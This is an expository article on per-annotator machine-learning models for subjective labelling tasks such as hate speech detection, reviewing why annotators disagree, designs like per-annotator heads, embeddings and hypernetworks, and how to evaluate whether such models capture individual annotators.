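# Per-annotator models and what their explanations show about disagreement in labelling

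## Why annotators disagree, and the idea of modelling each one

Annotators read texts and assign labels such as "hateful" or "not hateful", and developers use the labelled texts to train and test classifiers. Annotators often disagree about hate speech, toxicity and offensive language. A per-annotator model is a machine-learning model that predicts separately how each annotator would label a text. Some researchers now train a model on each annotator's labels, apply an explanation method to each model, and interpret differences between the explanations as differences in what the annotators care about. Whether this interpretation is right depends on why the annotators disagreed and on what else can make two models differ.

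In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) asked five American crowd workers whether the tweet "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)" was offensive. Three said it was not, and two said it was. Either answer is easy to defend, because the tweet is hostile but the word in brackets makes clear that it isn't a literal call to arson.

Dataset builders usually settle such splits by majority vote, which keeps the most common label and drops the others. The Fox News tweet then enters the training data as "not offensive", just like a tweet that all five annotators judged inoffensive. Leonardelli and colleagues collected labels for 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. The five annotators were unanimous on about 43 percent of them, split four to one on 29 percent and split three to two on 28 percent, so a majority vote overrules at least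 one annotator on more than half the tweets. The researchers had picked many tweets that looked hard to classify, and an ordinary sample would probably show less conflict. Agreement varies widely across datasets. *Seeing All Sides* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists full agreement on 69 percent of items in a set of tweets about Brexit and on 86 percent in a set of abusive conversations with chatbots.

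### From labelled texts to a classifier

A hate speech classifier usually starts from a pretrained encoder, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of a language from a large body of text and that turns any new text into a list of numbers. The standard version of BERT, a widely used encoder, turns a text into a vector h of 768 numbers. Developers add a small output layer on top, with its own weights W and b, which computes

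P(label | text) = softmax(Wh + b)

where softmax converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fine-tuning is the training that follows. The program runs labelled texts through the network, measures how far the predicted probabilities lie from the labels, and adjusts the weights of the output layer and the encoder slightly to shrink the error, usually over several passes through the data.

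This process is partly random. The output layer starts from random weights, the texts arrive in shuffled order, and many set-ups randomly switch off parts of the network during training. A random seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Two runs on identical data with different seeds produce slightly different classifiers, which may disagree about borderline texts.

Other small changes in training have a similar effect. To choose tweets for their study, Leonardelli and colleagues fine-tuned five BERT classifiers on the same pool of 15,000 labelled tweets, changing only the balance between classes, the repetition of examples or the size of the training portion. The five classifiers all agreed on about 92 percent of new tweets and split on the rest. These splits resemble annotator disagreement on a small scale, even though no difference of opinion caused them.

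### The table of labels, and agreement beyond chance

A dataset has disaggregated labels when its publishers keep each annotator's labels separate. Such a dataset is a table with a row for each text and a column for each annotator. In the invented example below, 1 means hateful, 0 means not hateful, and a dash means the annotator never saw the text.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
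| Text 1, contains a certain phrase | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | 1 |
| Text 2, contains the same phrase | – | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text 3, an open threat | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Text 4, a remark on the weather | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Annotators A and B consistently treat the phrase as hateful, and C, D and E consistently do not. The majority labels in the last column are inconsistent because text 1 and text 2 happened to go to different people. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that majority labels can contradict each other in this way even when no individual annotator is inconsistent, which adds noise to the data a classifier learns from.

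Real tables are much emptier than this one. The Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of posts from the social network Gab, has 27,665 posts, 18 annotators and 86,529 labels. A full table would need 497,970 labels, so about 83 percent of the cells are empty. Annotators also contribute very unequally. GoEmotions is a set of Reddit comments that 82 people labelled for emotions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that their individual contributions range from about 4,800 labels down to 3, from which a model can learn almost nothing about the annotator.

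To say how much two annotators agree, researchers correct for luck. Suppose that two people label the same 100 posts, that each calls 10 of them hateful, and that they coincide on 5 of those. They then agree on 5 hateful and 85 harmless posts, which is 90 percent. But two people who handed out the label "hateful" at random, one time in ten, would already agree on 82 percent of posts, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa relates the observed agreement Pₒ to this chance agreement Pₑ:

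κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means the two annotators disagree systematically. If each annotator had called half the posts hateful and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Because the same raw agreement can give very different kappas, *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) warns against comparing scores without considering how rare a label is. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha can also be used when some annotators haven't labelled every post.

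Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, tends to be low on subjective tasks. Belay and colleagues cite 0.27 for GoEmotions and 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. The score doesn't indicate why annotators disagree, since two thoughtful people with opposed convictions can produce the same kappa as two bored people clicking at random.

### The case for keeping every annotator's labels

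For a long time, most researchers treated low agreement as a defect in the data. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, trace this habit partly to a confusion between two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the group's average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. Someone from the community that a post attacks may understand its wording better than the other annotators do, and in that case the average may reflect prejudice.

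Perspectivism is the position that annotators' disagreement on subjective tasks is information to keep and model. In an early example, *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) created a separate set of reference labels for each group of annotators and trained a model on each set. On three English and Italian Twitter datasets, these models beat a baseline trained on fully merged labels. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021; AAAI version 2023) later set out the position in general terms and defined a weak and a strong form. Weak perspectivism means collecting many opinions on each text and possibly merging them afterwards. Strong perspectivism, which includes per-annotator models, means keeping the separate labels through training and evaluation.

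Basile and colleagues gave practical and political reasons for not merging annotators' labels. Disagreement identifies the borderline cases where a user most needs a warning, and a merged label presents the majority's opinion as objective fact. The group also joined the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, a wider call for researchers to publish each annotator's labels separately. Some in the field would drop the word "disagreement". In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right.

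The founders acknowledged that using more annotators costs more money and that evaluation is harder without a single correct label. They also listed as an open problem how to separate subjectivity from error, and when this is possible at all. If an annotator was tired or confused, a model of that annotator reproduces the effects of tiredness or confusion, which can't be identified from the labels alone.

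### The case against

A social media company cannot leave a post both up and down. It has a policy, and it needs people and models that apply the policy in the same way every time. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, therefore separate descriptive annotation, which invites annotators to give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one written standard. They tested the contrast on 200 Twitter posts with three randomly assigned groups of 20 annotators:

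- Annotators who said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20.
- Annotators who applied detailed guidelines reached 0.78.
- Annotators who received the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech reached 0.15.

The same posts can therefore look deeply divisive or nearly uncontroversial, depending on the instructions. The second group's agreement does not show that its members shared a view of hate speech, since the guidelines told them to set their own views aside. The third group's result is more awkward for anyone who models annotators, because its members had a definition and still disagreed as much as people who had none, on much the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people given little guidance fall back on their own judgement. In a dataset built with little guidance, an outsider cannot easily tell which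 labels annotators believed and which were guesses about what the researchers wanted.

A perspectivist can answer that the company can still merge opinions after a model has predicted each annotator's label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues do this by taking the majority of the predicted labels. This answers the practical objection fairly well, but somebody must still decide whose predictions count. Fleisig and colleagues also note that the field has no accepted way to judge the resulting single output except by its closeness to the old majority label.

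Disagreement can also come from carelessness, but the evidence on how often it does is mixed. For *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) had a linguist assign a likely reason to the disagreement on 2,574 of the tweets from *Agreeing to Disagree*. The linguist attributed 1,699 to subjectivity and only 12 to sloppy work. However, strict quality control had already removed most careless workers from that dataset, and the linguist had only the tweets to judge from. *VariErr NLI* (2024) found far more error in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items, wrote down their reasons and later reviewed them. On 188 items (37.6 percent), they rejected a label of their own as an error. The task is not hate speech and the items were chosen for their conflicting labels, but the result shows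 that many errors can look like differences of opinion until annotators review their work.

Annotators also change their own labels over time. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) gave 16 annotators the same items twice, two weeks apart. On 50 offensive-language items that had split earlier annotators, people matched their own first answer 74.4 percent of the time and each other's answers 68.3 percent of the time. The gap is only about six percentage points, so stable personal differences can explain much less of the disagreement than a comparison between people alone would suggest. The sample is small, and people would probably be more consistent on easier items.

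Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use the two measures together to tell subjective texts from ambiguous ones. High agreement with oneself and low agreement with others would indicate a subjective text, while low agreement on both measures would indicate an ambiguous one. To check this, two trained researchers sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their sorting did not match the agreement scores, and on the offensive-language items they agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.26. This low agreement is also a reason to treat the linguist's verdicts in the study by Sandri and colleagues as informed guesses.

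### What a model of one annotator could capture

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), the current survey of the field, sorts the sources of disagreement into data factors such as ambiguous wording, task factors such as unclear instructions, and annotator factors such as moral values, background or inattention. Across all three, it separates systematic from random variation. A model can learn a systematic tendency, because it recurs from text to text, but not a random slip such as a misclick. Systematic tendencies are not always principled. If an annotator always misreads a piece of slang, a good model will reproduce the misreading.

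Some evidence suggests that a good part of the variation is stable and personal. A case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) used a statistical model to divide disagreement into the effects of difficult items, lasting tendencies of individual annotators, and patterns in which particular annotators side with each other. The last two outweighed item difficulty. *Who and What?* (2026) similarly finds that individual reactions to particular items may explain more than annotators' characteristics or the items alone. Fleisig and colleagues also report that demographic categories such as gender and education often predict labels poorly. If so, a model of women or graduates as a group would miss much of what a model of one person might capture.

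Methods for explaining such models are less developed than methods for building them. Xu and Jurgens observe that most explanation methods address why a model gave one output and do little to explain why two annotators differ. To explain that difference, researchers follow four steps, each of which can fail in its own way. Suppose annotator A called the Fox News tweet offensive and annotator B did not.

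1. **Train a model for each annotator.** The researchers fit a model to A's labels and another to B's, or one shared model with a separate output for each. If A labelled few texts, A's model may reflect other people's labels or plain chance more than it reflects A.
2. **Explain each model.** They apply an explainer, commonly a feature attribution method, which scores each word for its contribution to a prediction. The scores may not match what the model actually uses.
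3. **Compare the explanations.** A's model might give most weight to "fire" and B's to "metaphorically". Two models of A alone, trained with different random seeds, might differ just as much.
4. **Interpret the difference.** The researchers conclude that A and B hold different values, meaning standards of what matters, such as avoiding harm or protecting free speech. A and B may in fact share those standards and differ only in how bad a tweet must seem before they call it offensive.

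## Training a model for each annotator

Designs for per-annotator models differ in how much of the model the annotators share. This determines how many labels inform the predictions for annotator A, and the ways in which the predictions for A and B can differ.

### Separate models

The simplest design is to fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained encoder for each annotator, using only that annotator's hate speech labels. Each copy predicts one label per text. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues call this an ensemble because they take a majority vote over the copies' predictions.

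Training a separate model for each annotator quickly becomes expensive. In *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025) counted the parameters (adjustable numbers) that several designs have to train. Their encoder was RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT with about 125 million parameters. The tweets from *Agreeing to Disagree* have 334 annotators, so separate models would need nearly 42 billion parameters. The shortage of labels is a harder problem, because money can't fix it once a dataset is finished. Those 334 people labelled about 160 tweets each on average. In another of the datasets, with 819 annotators, the average is 14, which is far too few to teach a model what offensive language is, let alone how one person sees it.

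A cheaper version freezes the encoder and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each annotator. The common LoRA type leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 2, B has two columns and A has two rows, so together they hold only 3,072. Ignatev and colleagues report training about 660,000 parameters per annotator, or 220 million for all 334 annotators, and each adapter still learns from one person's labels.

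### One encoder with a head for each annotator

A multi-task model has a single encoder for everyone and a small output layer, called a head, for each annotator. The encoder turns a text x into a vector h(x). Annotator a's head consists of a weight vector w_a and a single number b_a, the bias. The predicted probability that a labels the text hateful is

p_a(x) = σ(w_a · h(x) + b_a)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights determine which features of the text count for this annotator. The bias raises or lowers the score of every text equally, so it works like a severity threshold. With 768 numbers in h(x), a head costs 769 parameters, and 334 heads cost about 257,000, very little next to the encoder.

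Most annotators have not labelled most texts, so the loss, the error that training tries to shrink, leaves the empty cells out:

L = Σ_x Σ_{a ∈ A(x)} ℓ(y_a(x), p_a(x))

A(x) is the set of annotators who labelled text x, and y_a(x) is annotator a's label. The loss ℓ is −ln p if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. Xu and Jurgens also present this sum as the general training objective for models that treat each annotator as a task.

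Suppose A labelled a text hateful, B labelled it harmless and C never saw it. To keep the arithmetic short, let h(x) be just (1, 0.5) and let all biases start at zero. The heads start with weights (0.8, 0.4) for A, (0.2, 0.4) for B and (−0.5, 0.6) for C.

| | Label | Prediction before | Loss | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| B | 0 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| C | – | 0.450 | none | 0.435 |

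The total loss is 1.23. For each head with a label, training computes the error p − y, which is −0.27 for A and 0.60 for B. It then multiplies the error by h(x) and the step size, and subtracts the result from the head's weights. With a step size of 0.5, A's weights become (0.93, 0.47) and B's become (−0.10, 0.25), and their biases become 0.13 and −0.30. C's head doesn't change because it has no label.

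The encoder also changes. Its correction is the sum of each head's error times that head's weights, −0.27 × (0.8, 0.4) + 0.60 × (0.2, 0.4), or about (−0.10, 0.13). If the encoder could follow this correction exactly, h(x) would move to (1.05, 0.43). C's head is unchanged, but it would receive this new vector, and the prediction for C would drop from 0.450 to 0.435. The labels of A and B would therefore change the prediction for C, who did not label this text. Real steps are much smaller, but training repeats them thousands of times.

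### The experiments behind the multi-task design

Earlier researchers had added annotator-specific layers to neural networks, often to work out how reliable each annotator was. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues put one head per annotator on BERT to preserve the disagreement, and their work is the point of comparison for most later work on hate speech. On the Gab Hate Corpus, they compared an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels with three designs that predict each annotator's labels. These were a separate model for each annotator, the "multi-task" model with one head per annotator, and a "multi-label" model in which a single output layer produces one score per annotator. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged posts that are labelled hateful with the share of posts labelled hateful that the model flags.

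| Design | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-label baseline | 57.32 | – | 20.5 |
| Separate models | 53.54 | 60.94 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.94 | 60.65 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.49 | 63.20 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model did best on both kinds of label and took barely longer to train than the baseline. The separate models took seven times as long and predicted the majority label worst, presumably because several annotators had too few labels to train a good classifier.

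The gap between the multi-task and multi-label models is harder to explain. The multi-label output layer is all the vectors w_a stacked in one matrix. For a yes-or-no label, the two designs can produce exactly the same predictions, so the difference of 2.5 points on individual labels probably comes from details of the training. Since equivalent models can differ by this much, small differences in score are weak evidence that one design is better than another.

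The results on GoEmotions were weaker. The researchers trained a model for each of six emotions, and the multi-task model beat the baseline on only two, joy and sadness. Of the 82 annotators, 29 had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data and six had fewer than 100. Positive labels were also rare, at 1.6 percent for fear, so an annotator with 1,000 labels would have marked fear about 16 times. Some annotators' heads had no positive examples to train on. With only the 53 annotators who had more than 1,000 labels, the multi-task model beat the baseline on four of the six emotions, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

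The design also gives a simple measure of uncertainty, the variance of the predicted labels. If n₁ heads predict "hateful" and n₀ predict "not hateful", the variance is n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)², which is 0 when all heads agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. For the post "Are the democrats guilty of treason?", 7 of the 18 heads predicted "hateful", which gives 0.24. One in four of its annotators had called it hateful. On the Gab posts, this variance tracked the annotators' actual disagreement better than two standard measures, the classifier's own probability and the spread of its answers when parts of the network are randomly switched off. On GoEmotions it did better for every emotion, except joy in the full dataset. The variance also helped flag mistakes, as it averaged 0.049 when the multi-task model got the majority label right and 0.170 when it got it wrong.

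As a check, the researchers trained a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, with no heads and no information about who had labelled what. Its predictions correlated with the real disagreement at 0.47, about as well as the variance across heads did. A model can evidently learn which texts people disagree on without learning who takes which view, so the correlation for the heads does not show that they capture individuals.

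### Contested posts

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested the multi-task design on HateXplain, where three crowd workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. They gave a head to each of the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts. On unanimous posts, the heads together were right 82.6 percent of the time, against 80.1 percent for a model trained on majority labels. On disputed posts, the heads' accuracy fell to 54.5 percent, against 57.9 percent for the majority-label model. The drop was largest on disputed posts that the majority had called offensive, where the heads scored 24.5 percent and the majority-label model 45.4 percent. But when the heads were wrong about posts that had split annotators between "hateful" and "offensive", their average confidence was lower, at 0.495 against 0.710 for the majority-label model.

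The experiment by Muhumuza and colleagues is good evidence against using averaged heads to recover a majority label, but much weaker evidence about how well each head models a person. They conclude that the heads learned individual boundaries that don't carry over to contested posts. Their test can't quite establish this, because it compared the average of all 106 heads with the vote of the three people who happened to label the post. Even if every head predicted its annotator perfectly, the average would often disagree with a vote among three people. Averaging heads that disagree also automatically lowers confidence, and the researchers note that it can hide minority views that single heads have learned.

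Heads also get too little data when researchers divide annotators too finely. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, model how groups of annotators judge posts about particular target groups. One head for each combination would leave many heads with about 1 percent of the data, too little to train on without overfitting. They instead use one head for each annotator group and one for each target group, and add the two relevant scores. Ten groups of each kind then need 20 heads instead of 100.

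### A vector for each annotator

Some shared models have no separate heads. They take in the text together with the annotator's identity, which they represent as an annotator embedding, a learned list of numbers. A new annotator costs one more vector. AART, a design that Mokhberian and colleagues published in 2024, adds the annotator's vector f(a) to the text's vector e(x) and passes the sum to an output layer that everyone shares. If that layer is a single linear one with weights w and bias b, the score is

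w · (e(x) + f(a)) + b = w · e(x) + (w · f(a) + b)

The first term depends only on the text, and the part in brackets depends only on the annotator. Such a model can learn that A calls more posts offensive than B does, but it can't learn that A reacts to slurs and B to threats. An explainer that scores words by their effect on this sum would give A and B identical explanations, even if they react to different words.

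Models can avoid this limit by combining the two vectors earlier. A model by Deng and colleagues (2023) weights the annotator's vector differently for each text, then passes the result through further layers of the network, where it can interact with the words.

Gains in accuracy vary. Kanclerz, Gruza and colleagues (2022), in *What If Ground Truth Is Subjective?*, found that all their personalised hate speech models beat a general one on three datasets. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that, in earlier work by Kanclerz's group, a few labels per person were enough to improve results if the texts were highly controversial. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic, notes that the design by Deng and colleagues improved results on six of eight datasets. For its own data, where only three people labelled each dialect, the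 study instead uses one output per annotator. In the figures that Ignatev and colleagues collected, the design by Deng and colleagues scored 60.4 on tweets about Brexit, below the 64.6 of a majority-label model.

The vector can also come from an annotator's labelling history. *AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses a method from recommender systems to infer how strongly each annotator reacts to each of ten topics. During training, the network receives the text, the average vector of the annotators who chose a given label, and the label itself as a word such as "hate". At test time, it receives no label and predicts the merged label of the people who annotated the text. AnnoBERT therefore uses information about individuals but is not strictly a per-annotator model. On a set of Reddit posts labelled for misogyny, it raised the macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label,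 from BERT's 66.3 to 69.3. On the 170 test posts where annotators had disagreed, the gain was larger, from 53.3 to 58.4.

On a second dataset, Dynabench, the scores depended heavily on how the annotator vectors were made. Topic-based vectors scored 76.2, about the same as BERT without any annotator information. Vectors learned from scratch scored 64.8, and vectors made from the raw record of each person's labels scored about 39. The raw vectors mostly reflected how much each person had labelled. Three prolific annotators were far apart, and the other 17 were close together because their records were mostly empty. A researcher who mapped the annotators by these vectors might think they had different outlooks when they had only labelled different amounts.

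*QuMATL* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) gives each annotator a learned query, a vector that determines which parts of an image or video the model draws on. The model can then attend to different parts for different annotators, as well as use a different threshold for assigning a label. The method has so far been used for images and video, and it relies on far more labels per annotator than most text datasets offer. The two datasets that Zhang and colleagues built for it average 4,300 and 3,118 labels per annotator.

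### Adapters generated by another network

Ignatev and colleagues wanted the flexibility of separate adapters without training hundreds of them. They use a hypernetwork, a small network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes two learned vectors, one for the annotator and one for a layer of the encoder, and produces the matrices A and B for that layer. RoBERTa stays frozen, and training adjusts only the hypernetwork. Each annotator gets a different adapter, but a single hypernetwork, trained on everyone's labels, produces them all.

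For the 334 annotators of *Agreeing to Disagree*, this approach trains about 5.6 million parameters, compared with 220 million for separate adapters. With six annotators, as in the Brexit tweets, separate adapters need fewer, at 4.0 million compared with 5.3 million. The approach's F1 score, averaged over annotators, was 70.2 on the *Agreeing to Disagree* tweets, about level with AART's 69.7. On a dataset of irony it was 53.2, below both AART's 59.7 and a majority-label model's 58.6.

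The method is also slow, training at about a quarter of a step per second compared with four for an ordinary classifier, and it cannot handle annotators who are absent from the training data. With a higher learning rate or less dropout, it often learned to give every text the most common label. On the Brexit tweets, its F1 score averaged 58.3 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8. If the predictions vary that much between random seeds, explanations of them will probably vary too.

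### One model for each group of similar annotators

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues saw that a separate head for each annotator would be impractical for datasets with thousands of annotators, and suggested grouping annotators who agree. Belay and colleagues have now tried this. They compute Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators on the texts that both labelled, and use 1 − κ as the distance between them. A standard clustering algorithm then forms as many groups as the smallest number of labels on any text, usually three. Within each group, a majority vote produces one label per text, and the groups replace the annotators in any of the three older designs.

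Grouping annotators evens out the supply of labels to some extent. Eleven people labelled a set of Nigerian Pidgin tweets for sentiment, one supplying 7,982 labels and another only 676. The three groups had 9,736, 8,208 and 1,266 labels. Of the 40 datasets in the study, 15 had enough annotators to make grouping worthwhile. On 11 of these, multi-task models with a head per group scored higher than models with a head per person.

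Some of the largest gains are suspect. On the Nigerian Pidgin tweets, macro F1 rose from 25.1 with a head per person to 62.5 with a head per group. But 55 percent of those tweets are negative, and a program that labelled every tweet negative would score about 24. The model with a head per person had apparently learned almost nothing, and neither had the majority-label baseline, which scored 23.5. Since only the model with a head per group seems to have trained properly, the comparison is weak evidence about perspectives.

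Belay and colleagues also scored every model against the majority label of the whole dataset, so their results don't show whether a group's model predicts its members' labels well. Grouping still relies on a majority vote, but within each group. If annotator A usually agrees with the group but labels slurs differently, the vote removes the labels where A differs from the group.

### What sharing does to differences between annotators

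The numbers of trained parameters below are for RoBERTa-base and the 334 annotators in *Agreeing to Disagree*. The figure for groups assumes five separate models, since each tweet has at least five labels.

| Design | Trained parameters | How predictions for two annotators can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 42 billion | In any way, including by chance |
| Separate adapters | 220 million | In how the encoder processes the text |
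| One head each | 125 million | In how they weigh the same text vector, and in threshold |
| Added embedding with a linear output layer | 125 million | In threshold only |
| Hypernetwork | 5.6 million | In how the encoder processes the text, within what one small network can generate |
| One model per group | 625 million | Not at all within a group |

A model shared between annotators makes up for one person's missing labels by learning from other people's, which makes its predictions for different annotators more alike. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate designs by training language models to imitate four annotators, including their written reasons, on judging whether one sentence follows from another or paraphrases it. One version had a separate adapter for each annotator, and another had a single adapter that received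 the annotator's ID. The single adapter learned from all four people's data but distinguished between them much less well. This result may not hold for hate speech, and each of these annotators had supplied hundreds of labels, which many datasets lack.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a broader comparison of 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. It found larger errors for annotators who often disagreed with others, but no significant effect of how few labels someone had given. Borrowing from other annotators' labels would produce this pattern. Those labels are enough to predict someone with 20 labels well if that person mostly agrees with everyone else, but they misrepresent a dissenter who has given just as few.

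Separate models have the opposite weakness. They can differ even if A and B see hate speech in the same way, because each model has its own random seed and usually its own small set of labels. Part of any difference between their explanations may therefore be training noise. Two heads on one encoder share the encoder's random variation, but each head still starts from its own random weights, and a head with few labels may stay close to them. If explanations from a shared model look alike, A may agree with B, or A may have provided too few labels for the model to learn how they differ.

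## Checking that the models capture the annotators

Suppose the model of annotator A gives most weight to the word "fire" in the Fox News tweet. This describes the model, and it is evidence about A only if the model also predicts A's labels on texts it wasn't trained on, since a model can memorise its training labels. A model can also predict the majority's labels instead of A's, so the most important test texts are those where A disagrees with the other annotators. On all other texts, a model of A and a model of the majority should give the same label, so a correct prediction doesn't show which of the two researchers have trained.

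### Scoring the texts where an annotator dissents

Suppose A labels 100 test posts as hateful or not and agrees with the majority on 90 of them. Three possible models of A would score as follows.

| Model | Correct where A agrees (of 90) | Correct where A dissents (of 10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the majority label | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Has learned some of A's habits | 84 | 6 | 90% |
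| Always predicts the opposite of the majority | 0 | 10 | 10% |

The first model captures nothing about A, yet it is as accurate as the second. The third model gets every dissent right but is useless, so researchers need separate scores for the posts where A dissents and the posts where A doesn't.

Scores on dissents are imprecise because dissents are rare. If a model gets 6 of 10 dissents right, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. In the tweets from *Agreeing to Disagree*, about 17 percent of individual labels go against the majority, so it takes roughly 60 test labels from an annotator to get ten dissents. Misclicks are also more common among dissents than among other labels, because a misclick on a post that everyone else finds harmless looks like a minority opinion. If three of A's ten dissents are misclicks, even an excellent model will probably get only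 about seven right.

Few researchers report scores of this kind. *What Majority Labels Hide* says that no known study had measured how each way of training affects contested and unanimous texts separately, although Muhumuza and colleagues had published such a comparison for HateXplain five months earlier. About 70 percent of their models' predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label, whether the models were trained on majority labels or with a head for each annotator. Because Muhumuza and colleagues scored only the averaged heads, the figure doesn't show how often a single head predicts its own annotator's dissents.

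Always guessing the most common label in the training data is an even cruder baseline, but it can be hard to beat. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted each annotator's labels. In one dataset, 506 annotators judged whether replies on social media were ironic. The baseline was wrong 31.6 percent of the time and the winning system 28.9 percent, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. The organisers suspect that the large number of annotators made the task hard. On a dataset of inferences between sentences, where the same four people labelled everything, the best system had an error of 0.124, compared with 0.345 for the baseline. But the leading systems on that dataset also used the annotators' written explanations, which most hate speech datasets lack.

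### Giving each annotator equal weight

A model can score well across all labels combined and still predict some annotators poorly. Suppose it correctly predicts 90 percent of one annotator's 900 test labels, but only 50 percent of the 10 labels from each of ten others. Its overall accuracy is 86 percent, but its average accuracy across the 11 annotators is only 54 percent. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023), which proposed the AART design, therefore computes an F1 score for each annotator and averages these scores. *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (2023) does the same and also examines the range of the scores, which the average does not show.

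A model that predicts the majority label well may still not capture individual annotators. In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024), the methods that best predicted individual labels were not the ones that best predicted the majority label. A model that received only the text was sometimes the best at predicting the majority label, but it got individuals' labels wrong more often. Ignatev and colleagues also check whether the predicted amount of disagreement on each text matches the real amount, but, as with the variance across heads, a match is not evidence that the model captures individuals.

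### Larger errors for people who disagree

Lowmanstone and colleagues provide the broadest evidence about which annotators such models predict well. Their 46 English datasets cover hate speech, toxicity, politeness, emotion and other subjects, and the labels are either yes-or-no answers or ratings on a scale. Five of their 15 algorithms are multi-task models with different encoders. The others include methods from recommender systems and three simple averages. They held out 5 percent of the labels in each dataset and ran each algorithm once.

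They gave every annotator a disagreement score. For each text, they computed the share of the other annotators who had chosen a different label, and then averaged these shares over the texts. If two of four people differ from A on one text and none of three on another, A's score is (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. Sparsity is the share of the dataset's texts that the annotator did not label. A regression then related both to the prediction error:

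Y = α + β_D D + β_S S + γ C + ε

Y is the error of one algorithm on one annotator, measured as the mean squared error divided by the square of the rating range. For yes-or-no labels and predictions, this is the share of mistakes. α is a separate constant for each pair of dataset and algorithm, so the regression compares annotators only with others in the same dataset. D and S are the annotator's disagreement and sparsity, in standard deviations from the dataset's average. C adjusts for the number of test labels, and ε is the part of the error that the regression leaves unexplained.

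| | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, β_D | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Sparsity, β_S | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

On a yes-or-no task, one standard deviation more disagreement therefore goes with about 2.5 more mistakes per 100 labels. This modest effect remained when Lowmanstone and colleagues resampled the 16 families of datasets 10,000 times, and when they left out each family of algorithms in turn. The algorithms were not significantly better at predicting people who had given more labels.

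The regression doesn't show why dissenters are harder to predict. Some may have unusual convictions, and others may have clicked carelessly, which would raise both their disagreement and the prediction error. Many annotators also have few test labels. In the Wikipedia toxicity data, annotators have about 23 labels on average, so only about one each went into the test, compared with about 39 each for the Brexit tweets. Lowmanstone and colleagues gave more weight to annotators with more test labels, which helps.

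The data split may also have favoured people who agree with others. It held out single labels, not whole texts, so an algorithm had usually been trained on other people's labels for the same text. On some datasets, the best of all 15 algorithms just predicted the average of those labels. This is the first model in the invented example above, which ignores its annotator and so does badly on dissenters.

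Whatever the cause, the annotators whose differences from others are most interesting tend to have the least trustworthy models. A striking explanation for a dissenter's model therefore needs more checking than an unremarkable one for a conformist's model, and a good average score over all annotators is not enough to show that the dissenter's model is reliable.

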